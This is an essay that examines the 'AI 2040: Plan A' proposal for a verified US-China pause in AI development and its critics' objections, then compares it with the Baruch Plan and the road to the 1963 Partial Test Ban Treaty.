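"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that investigators find 98.5% of China's chips and that China uses the hidden 1.5% to build the most dangerous military AI it can. In one version, the secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million. Plan A calculates that a project this small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is reassuring if the 98.5% figure is right. If investigators found only 94%, the hidden share would be four times as large,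 and cheating would probably give China a decisive advantage sooner.

### Data centres that a rival can disable

Factories keep making chips during a long pause, so the world may have ten or a hundred times as much compute when the deal ends as when it began. A new race would then run much faster than the one the deal stopped. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls this danger the "dry tinder" problem.

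*AI 2040: Plan A* tries to ensure that the new chips are destroyed if the deal collapses. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them, China in Canada and America in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move on the Chinese sites, and China destroys its own chips to keep America from getting them. America does the same in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, also mentions the option of kill switches that the rival controls.

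Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that America could easily capture them. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the money is good enough.

The risk of a false alarm seems more serious. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a government can detect a rival's missile launch by radar, and the rival knows this. Nothing comparable would show that a rival had begun a dangerous leap in AI, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. Governments might also destroy the chips for other reasons. For example, if China's economy needed AI less than America's did, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips.

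Destroying chips kills nobody directly, which is a large advantage over nuclear deterrence. But when only 8% of Americans have jobs, the machines in Mongolia are doing much of America's work, so a president who lost them because of a mistake would face an economic disaster.

### Planning for a deal that ends

Past arms control agreements made the authors doubt that any deal would last. Alexander cites the START agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades until the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's warning that "treaties can't last forever".

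AI 2040: Plan A predicts that the deal will end, so it proposes using the time it provides. If the deal will hold for only a decade or two, the two countries should develop a safe form of advanced AI within that period, which is why they resume training after the initial halt. Secret projects and better technology are also reasons not to wait. Chips and methods improve every year, and once somebody can train a dangerous system on a university department's computers, inspectors could not find every such project.

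Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that AI 2040's individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", which is broader and so should be more likely. Friedman also reports the project's estimate that the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming badly impaired within ten years. On the figures Friedman reports, there is about a 2% to 8% chance that governments make the deal and it survives a decade in good condition.

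A 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, a deal would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years. The START agreements lasted long enough for everything Plan A needs to do, and the Iran deal fell far short. These two precedents are compatible with a ten-year risk of about one half, but they are too few to support a more precise estimate.

These odds make the plan for destroying chips essential. Larsen argues that building more data centres during the deal makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of the new chips are reliable. If the deal collapses and the chips are not destroyed, the world could end up in a faster race than the one it escaped. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly warns that an ineffective pause can use up political support and America's lead, and leave more chips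 behind. It still holds that a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

### Whether both governments could accept the terms

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger isn't enough to produce a deal. America and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If America kept its lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as a way of holding China down. Inspectors can't help if the two sides can't agree on how to divide the benefits.

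Mowshowitz admits that there may be no terms both sides would accept, but he argues that many agreements looked impossible until governments were under enough pressure, and that people often find a way to trade when there is a lot to gain. This is true of the agreements that governments eventually made. Agreements that were never made are easier to forget, so we can't judge how often pressure works from the successes alone.

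China might also see no need for a deal. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising country may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to save itself. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would weaken China's reason to agree but strengthen America's, because the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

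The reply is correct, but a deal needs both countries, and a change in who leads only changes which one wants it. Both will want a deal at the same time only if both fear AI itself. Friedman doubts that even this fear would be enough. Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

American politics is another obstacle. "AI 2040: Plan A" assumes a wise president, but as Friedman points out, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear disputes over property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's approval. A president could bypass the Senate by making a political commitment instead, but the next president could abandon it as easily as Trump left the Iran deal.

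"AI 2040: Plan A" expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan because it would take away their chance of enormous power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after the scenario appeared, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Supporting such a power is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors and publishing research, but this support suggests that company opposition is less firm than the scenario assumes.

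### Three years to build the inspections

Friedman's other main objection is to the scenario's timeline, which goes from early prototypes to mutual inspections and an accounting of nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years. He notes that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

This conflicts less with the estimate of one to two years than it seems to. Engineers might develop the equipment that quickly once somebody pays for it and treats it as urgent. But installing it in thousands of buildings, training inspectors and agreeing on what counts as a violation would take longer, and in the scenario most politicians become interested only in 2028. "AI 2040: Plan A" accepts that late equipment would make the deal riskier, slower and more expensive, but still favors going ahead.

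Friedman would start with less than Plan A, with emergency hotlines, joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, notice of large projects, and limited visits to civilian data centres that each side has declared. Each step would be easy to reverse, and a system like Plan A's would be a distant possibility. Governments could start on this sooner, and each success would make the next step easier. The main disagreement is over how much time is left before superintelligence. A gradual approach could still be at the hotline stage if superintelligence arrives in 2030, but rushing into a vast inspection system would be a serious mistake if it is decades away.

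### Who settles a dispute

Even if inspections work and each government knows what the other is doing, they still have to decide what to forbid. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 to make AI systems that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because their safety tests are designed for systems that don't change after testing. The US President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

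The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is what governments do when they have no agreement. A treaty should narrow what they can fight over and give them a procedure for settling the rest, as the World Trade Organization was meant to do for trade. Plan A details how to destroy the chips if cooperation fails, but it has almost no procedure for settling lesser disputes. The critic suspects this is because any procedure that satisfied either America or China would probably be unacceptable to the other.

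The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The author added that even without one, openness and the threat of destruction would be better than an uncontrolled race. That is a reasonable defence of the plan's end state, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign. An official in Beijing would have to trade an uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger of a rival that could cripple China's economy, with no agreed rules about when it could do so.

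The same critic worries about privacy. The equipment that lets inspectors monitor the chips would also let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, at a time when people use them for almost everything. The author answered that the other plans, apart from a complete shutdown, would be worse because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did, and added that Plan A would still work if far more conversations stayed private. Counting missiles doesn't require access to ordinary people's conversations, so AI inspections could meet a kind of public resistance that nuclear inspections did not.

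### A longer halt instead

Some critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expects that people working with AI on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying the plan, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project conceded that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A", but its main worry is that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

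A draft international agreement from November 2025 takes this stricter course. America and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of dangerous AI until it can proceed safely, while people keep using today's applications. Members would limit the amount of computation in any training run, restrict dangerous research and track chips to check on each other. The agreement would take effect in stages, which is closer to how diplomats usually work. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it is missing, whereas Plan A assumes that will exists. The agreement has no target date like 2040, so it might have to last much longer than Plan A and would depend more on governments staying committed.

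### Having a plan ready

The authors answer most charges of political naivety by arguing that a crisis could make the plan possible. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. He asks opponents to consider what a frightened government would do without Plan A, and whether they would prefer that. Kokotajlo told Alexander that the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal is at least as good.

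Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid-19. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected Donald Trump's government to pay large unemployment benefits, or governments to tell people to stay at home for months. Within weeks such measures were normal, and better planning in January and February would have been very valuable.

The example supports only part of the argument. A government can send money to its own citizens without a rival's agreement. Plan A would need a crisis that frightened Washington and Beijing at about the same time and led them to similar conclusions. A crisis could easily make them trust each other less instead. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, China might suspect the attack was deliberate.

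To reduce this problem, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about AI decide in advance which events would change their minds, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally bad pandemic. Sceptics could agree to this because they don't expect such events, and people worried about AI could agree because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines in AI.

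Even without a crisis or a promise, diplomats can draft a treaty years before anybody wants to sign it, as they did before the Cuban missile crisis. Verification equipment takes longer to prepare and costs more, so a government that waits for an emergency may have a treaty but no way to check compliance. Even a detailed plan offered at the right moment can fail. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union never accepted the plan.

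## The Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere, from uranium mining to finished weapons. The United States offered to stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had once the authority was running.

The Baruch Plan resembles the treaties in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* more closely than anything else in the nuclear record. The offer was sudden, covered nearly everything, and came from the country that was ahead. But the Soviet Union rejected it, and it was never signed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

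H. G. Wells imagined a swift settlement of this kind before anyone knew how to build nuclear weapons. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a war fought with "atomic bombs" ruins the great cities, and the surviving rulers meet beside an Italian lake and quickly agree to form a world government. One king keeps a secret store of bombs and tries to destroy the assembly, but he fails and dies. The war in the novel had wrecked the states that might have objected to the settlement, whereas in 1946 the two governments that mattered most, the United States and the Soviet Union, had just won a war.

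### Ten months from the bomb to the plan

Rydell's *Going for Baruch* traces the diplomacy that began on 15 November 1945, when President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration. The three leaders called for a UN commission to work out how to eliminate the destructive use of atomic energy and promote its peaceful use. They warned that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. The Soviet Union joined the proposal at a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution.

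The Assembly told the Commission to work in separate stages, each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. So all the major powers had accepted a step-by-step approach before the talks began, but they had not agreed on the steps or their order.

The United States still had no plan to present. In January, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The group worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks and finished on 16 March. Its study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer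 and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

This was very fast, but one government was writing alone, and in March 1946 it had not yet started bargaining with other countries. Such bargaining took up most of the three years between the American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its signature.

### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants began with the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. They tried to find a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that the plan could not provide security.

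The main difficulty was that making fuel for power stations and making bombs involve nearly the same steps for most of the process. Inspectors at a lawful factory would have to work out what its owners intended. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. They would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. To catch a clever cheat, the inspectors would need to know as much as the operators and be at least as inventive. Barnard and colleagues doubted that such people would take the job, because policing others gave them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

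Inspection could also feed the suspicion that tempts governments to cheat first, because it would set hundreds of foreigners to questioning a country's citizens.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the uranium mines and the plants that turned ore into bomb material. It would do its own research, even on explosives, to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it. Countries could still run less dangerous reactors under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any mine or enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. *AI 2040: Plan A* uses a similar idea when it moves all advanced chips into licensed data centres.

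The scheme depended on two technical claims. One was that nobody could make atomic energy without uranium, which gave the Authority something definite to control. The other was that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in a hard-to-remove substance that made the fuel useless for bombs. Countries could then have safely kept their own power stations. Other scientists attacked the idea of denaturing within weeks, and it turned out to be mistaken. Baruch told the Commission that the public had overestimated it.

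The consultants also planned for what would happen if the deal failed. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and could seize their own, so nobody would gain a decisive lead by breaking the deal. *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further by placing each country's data centres where its rival could capture them.

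### Baruch's terms

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress respected him. Rydell recounts that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and brought in his own advisers.

Baruch's most famous change to the consultants' plan was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The consultants had left enforcement out because, according to OSTI's *International Control*, they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Each of the five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council, and Baruch proposed to remove that right in atomic matters. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that speed was essential because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

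Time's *Faces to the Sun* describes a warm reception in the hall, followed by private complaints from delegates that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was also pointless. A veto can stop the UN from authorising a punishment, but it can't stop a country from acting without the UN. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, the only serious penalty would have been war, and America could have threatened that without a vote. The clause was worth little to the United States but mattered more to the Soviet Union, which faced an American-led majority in the UN and had few other protections there. Baruch talked about the clause so much in public that he could hardly drop it later.

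In two less prominent changes, Baruch gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining and put more emphasis on an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The proposed survey caused a surprising amount of trouble because most of what it would reveal was about the Soviet Union.

### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty under which countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported two days later that countries would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violators. Each government would therefore be responsible for punishing its own people, and the veto would stay. Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to see that countries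 kept the agreement.

In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called this a "thoroughly disingenuous proposition" that avoided the real issue of inspection. In late July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko denied that he wanted only national punishments and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. But he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

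The Americans had some reason to be angry. If every country had promised to destroy its atomic bombs within three months, only the United States would have had any to destroy. The Soviet Union would have had to give up only its unacknowledged bomb project.

### Who goes first

Both plans would have ended with no national atomic weapons and some form of international control. But they put the steps in opposite orders, and this was probably the hardest part of the dispute.

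An agreement that takes years to carry out can collapse at any point, so each government has to consider where it would stand if the other side walked out after each stage. A plan that is fair to both sides once complete can still be very dangerous for one of them partway through. The table applies this test to the American plan. The four stages are a simplification, since Baruch left the exact schedule to negotiation.

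| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | If the deal collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Some theoretical knowledge | Nothing | A Soviet bomb might come up to a year sooner |
| 2. Survey of uranium and thorium | Its own figures for raw materials | The size and location of its deposits | America still has its bombs and knows far more about its rival |
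| 3. Transfer of mines and plants | Legal control of its plants, which stay on American soil | Its mines and its own route to a bomb | America still has its bombs and can take back its plants; the Soviet Union has lost years |
| 4. End of the American arsenal | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them | Nothing more | Neither side has bombs, but America has more experience of making them |

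The first stage carried a modest risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the talks might save a well-equipped country one year out of five. After that, the United States was fairly safe until the last stage. The consultants had intended this, and wrote that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

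The second stage was the worst for the Soviet Union. Its main protection against American bombs was that nobody in Washington knew where its atomic facilities were, and once surveyors had found them, it could not make their locations secret again. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls the survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could collect the information and then leave.

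Gromyko's plan began with the Baruch Plan's last stage, the destruction of American bombs. The United States would have destroyed them within three months, in return for a Soviet promise that nobody yet knew how to verify. If the deal had then collapsed, the United States would have lost its arsenal and learned nothing about the Soviet programme, which could have continued in secret. The country would not have been helpless, because it would still have had its factories and scientists, but no president could have persuaded Congress to accept these terms.

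Negotiators often get round this kind of problem by dividing the exchange into small, equal steps, such as a hundred missiles for a hundred missiles. That requires the two sides to hold similar things. In 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had secrets, such as the location of its uranium, and it was hard to value one against the other. Even an exchange of scientific information could be lopsided, because the Americans had most of it.

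The Americans had briefly tried a looser timetable. The State Department plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 let one stage begin before the previous one had finished. Byrnes also left out important passages about the stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### From the December vote to the Soviet test

The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. According to documents from Stalin's files discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary, and the next day his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan in a UN speech as a way to preserve the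 American monopoly. Molotov also warned that others might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

Molotov still wanted the ban first. In the part of the speech reproduced in Past Daily's *October 29 1946 Molotov at the UN Cold War Poker Game* (2021), he noted that nations had banned poison gas after the First World War, and argued that only a ban on atomic weapons would make a free discussion of control possible. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. This changed the wording of the Soviet position, but Molotov explained that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, so the change may have been only a response to bad publicity. The new bodies would also have belonged to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union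 had a veto.

At the end of December, ten of the Commission's 12 members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records that Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban on atomic weapons, and that the majority replied that a ban belonged inside a complete control treaty. After six months of talks, the two sides still disagreed about whether a ban should come before controls. The chairman sent the report to the UN Security Council on 31 December, where the Soviet Union could veto it despite the Commission's majority.

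The talks failed slowly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the Commission's work through a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate. By then Communist governments were taking over eastern Europe, and the Berlin blockade was about to begin. When the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, the Ukrainian delegate Dmitry Manuilsky told the UN Security Council that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national armaments. The Assembly asked the negotiators to keep trying.

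In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Soviet delegation left the discussions in January 1950, and two years later the General Assembly dissolved the Commission. Governments later turned to safeguards on nationally owned plants, an approach that Acheson's consultants had expected to fail.

### What secrecy did to the talks

The Americans negotiated without a clear idea of how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, usually estimated twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

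Groves won the argument partly because nobody could check his reasons. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world uranium output. Scientists who doubted that this would stop the Soviet Union could not discuss it freely, because secrecy rules kept them from talking to people in other parts of the project. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's confidence in a long monopoly directly to Groves. If the monopoly would last until the 1960s, the United States had little to lose from a failed negotiation in 1946, and so little reason to compromise.

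Few people knew how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. The United States was therefore asking the Soviet Union to make large concessions in return for a few bombs, although the factories that could build others were worth much more than the bombs.

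Secrecy also shaped public opinion. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic information, and support for international control fell sharply. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal, though scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public. The army itself had published a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945, with Groves's approval. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

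The Soviet Union had strong security reasons for keeping inspectors out. Several American generals favoured attacking it before it could build a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. American planners struggled to choose targets in the late 1940s because they knew so little about the country, and international inspectors would have provided the missing information. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have given the Americans enough information to reassure them without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

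### Bomb tests during the negotiations

On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another underwater on 25 July. The tests looked bad because the United States had just offered to give up the weapon.

The tests broke no promise, since Baruch had said openly that America would keep making bombs until the controls were working. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep producing bombs for most of the transition. The explosions were a very visible example of what *Pravda* was objecting to.

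Historians have argued about whether the tests were diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute them to rivalry between the American armed services, which were competing for control of atomic weapons and the money that came with them. This is quite plausible, but Soviet officials had no reason to find it reassuring. The tests probably did little to change the result, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, almost a year earlier.

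### Was the American offer sincere?

The Americans involved differed in their commitment to international control. Oppenheimer and the other consultants seem to have believed their plan could work. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let it go forward, but by the middle of the year he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Most historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Baruch was only weakly committed to control and preferred no deal to a compromise because he expected America to stay ahead for decades. Shane Maddock goes further and suggests Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

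Maddock's reading is hard to prove or disprove, because a cautious government making an honest offer would also have wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked. Soviet acceptance would not have settled the question at once, since America would have given up little in the early stages and a president would not have had to hand over the last bomb until years later.

By mid-1946, when serious bargaining should have begun, neither the American nor the Soviet government expected much from it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that both were by then negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that the Soviet side also hoped to learn more about the American programme.

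### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Most historians think Stalin would not have agreed to international control of the bomb. He did not seem to fear the bomb or an arms race very much, and he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives the usual explanation, that he would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb of his own. Gromyko agreed forty years later, saying he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

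Gromyko was there, but he made the remark some forty years later, and it conveniently spreads the blame. The crash programme is better evidence, because Stalin started it ten months before Baruch spoke, so neither the veto clause nor the survey can have caused it. Still, a country may build a weapon and be willing to trade it away, and without a programme Stalin would have had very little to trade. His files show that he and Molotov followed the UN talks closely and edited the wording. According to the Wilson Center, this does not mean that they thought an agreement was possible, or wanted one.

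Scholars disagree more about how much American diplomacy mattered. Wu describes negotiations marked by excessive reliance on a technical plan and a lack of attention to Soviet requirements. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that American policymaking was muddled, but they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough, so clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved the plan.

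Their argument is persuasive about the plan as a whole. It is less useful for judging whether a smaller agreement was possible, such as an exchange of scientists or a limit on testing, because neither side put its main effort into finding one. The Americans would accept only control of the whole field, so disagreement about any part of it would leave them with no agreement at all.

### Broad support that did not last

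Zaidi and Dafoe are most surprised that the plan got as far as it did. Giving mines and factories to an international body would normally have sounded absurd to the American government. They find that such ideas can become official policy when a new technology is alarming and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 a terrible war had just ended, governments were founding new international institutions, and the scientists who had built the bomb were famous and campaigning for international control of it.

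According to the same study, this support was tenuous and sometimes cynical. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Other officials thought the public wanted to see negotiations, and thought they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Some backed Baruch's version because it seemed to risk little. People with these motives could all support the plan while it was only a proposal, but few would give up much to save it.

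Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, changed his mind quickly. At first he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise before America shared anything, but by September 1945 he was urging a direct agreement with Moscow without that condition. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, a little mischievously, that advocates of idealistic policies should look for officials who are leaving office.

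In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. The scientists lost time because they spent much of 1946 fighting to keep the army from controlling atomic energy at home. By the middle of 1947, even Oppenheimer had given up, and he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

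Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine the plan succeeding only in a very different world. Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or leaders on both sides might have been far more afraid of an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union might also have been equally strong, which would have made a fair exchange easier to find. The Soviet test of 1949 was a first step towards that equality. Ten years later the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and had still not signed an agreement to limit them.

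## The Cuban missile crisis and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Americans usually call it the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had ended nine months earlier, and the final talks in Moscow had taken ten days. The treaty is the strongest candidate for a real agreement that rivals reached quickly because they had been badly frightened.

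But the three governments had been arguing about a test ban for years, and the American and British text that Harriman took to Moscow was eight weeks old when the crisis began.

### Fallout from Castle Bravo

On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was 15 megatons, roughly 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, spread for hundreds of miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died, and Burr and Montford (2003) write that radiation certainly played a role in the death in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records.

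On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in parliament for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. In May President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a halt might put the Soviet Union on the spot. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that fallout harmed anyone, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule it. In 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban as part of a much larger disarmament plan, which was never agreed.

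The three nuclear powers tested 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. American support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.

### Scientists first, then a halt

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first wanted to know whether they could detect cheating. They agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send scientists to Geneva that summer to study the problem.

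The scientists looked at four kinds of evidence: radioactive particles in the air, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, or 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would work at the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site. Still, scientists from both sides agreed on the 1958 report before the negotiations started, whereas American consultants alone had written the technical study for the Baruch Plan in 1946.

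The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. All three countries hurried through some last tests before formal talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The halt then held for nearly three years, across two presidencies, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies from the American research organisation CNA.

This moratorium is probably the closest real precedent for the halt in training that opens the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It shows that rivals can stop quickly without a treaty, but also that a halt doesn't guarantee successful talks or trust between the two sides in the meantime. In April 1961 the director of the CIA told President Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence noticed a small Soviet test.

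### The trouble with underground tests

A nuclear explosion deep underground may leave no sign outside the country except a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors so they could tell explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over these visits.

Soon after the talks began, the Americans decided that underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Air Force analysts studied American underground tests from the autumn of 1958 and concluded that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes that looked like explosions than the scientists had estimated. The United States presented this finding to the Soviet delegation in January 1959, but the delegation refused to reopen the technical questions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had expected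 the Soviets to see the change of position as a breach of faith.

The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, as Soviet scientists argued at the time. Burr and Montford explain that the error took years to find because the work was so secret. American secrecy had done similar damage during the Baruch Plan talks.

Opponents of a ban also developed theories about how to cheat. Albert Latter, a scientist at RAND, a military research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb inside an enormous cavern would muffle the tremor. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could look like one of half a kiloton. Digging the cavern would have been extremely difficult, since even a 10-kiloton test needed about a million cubic metres, but nobody could show that it was impossible. In July 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors might have to check about 1,715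 tremors a year to have a good chance of catching small tests.

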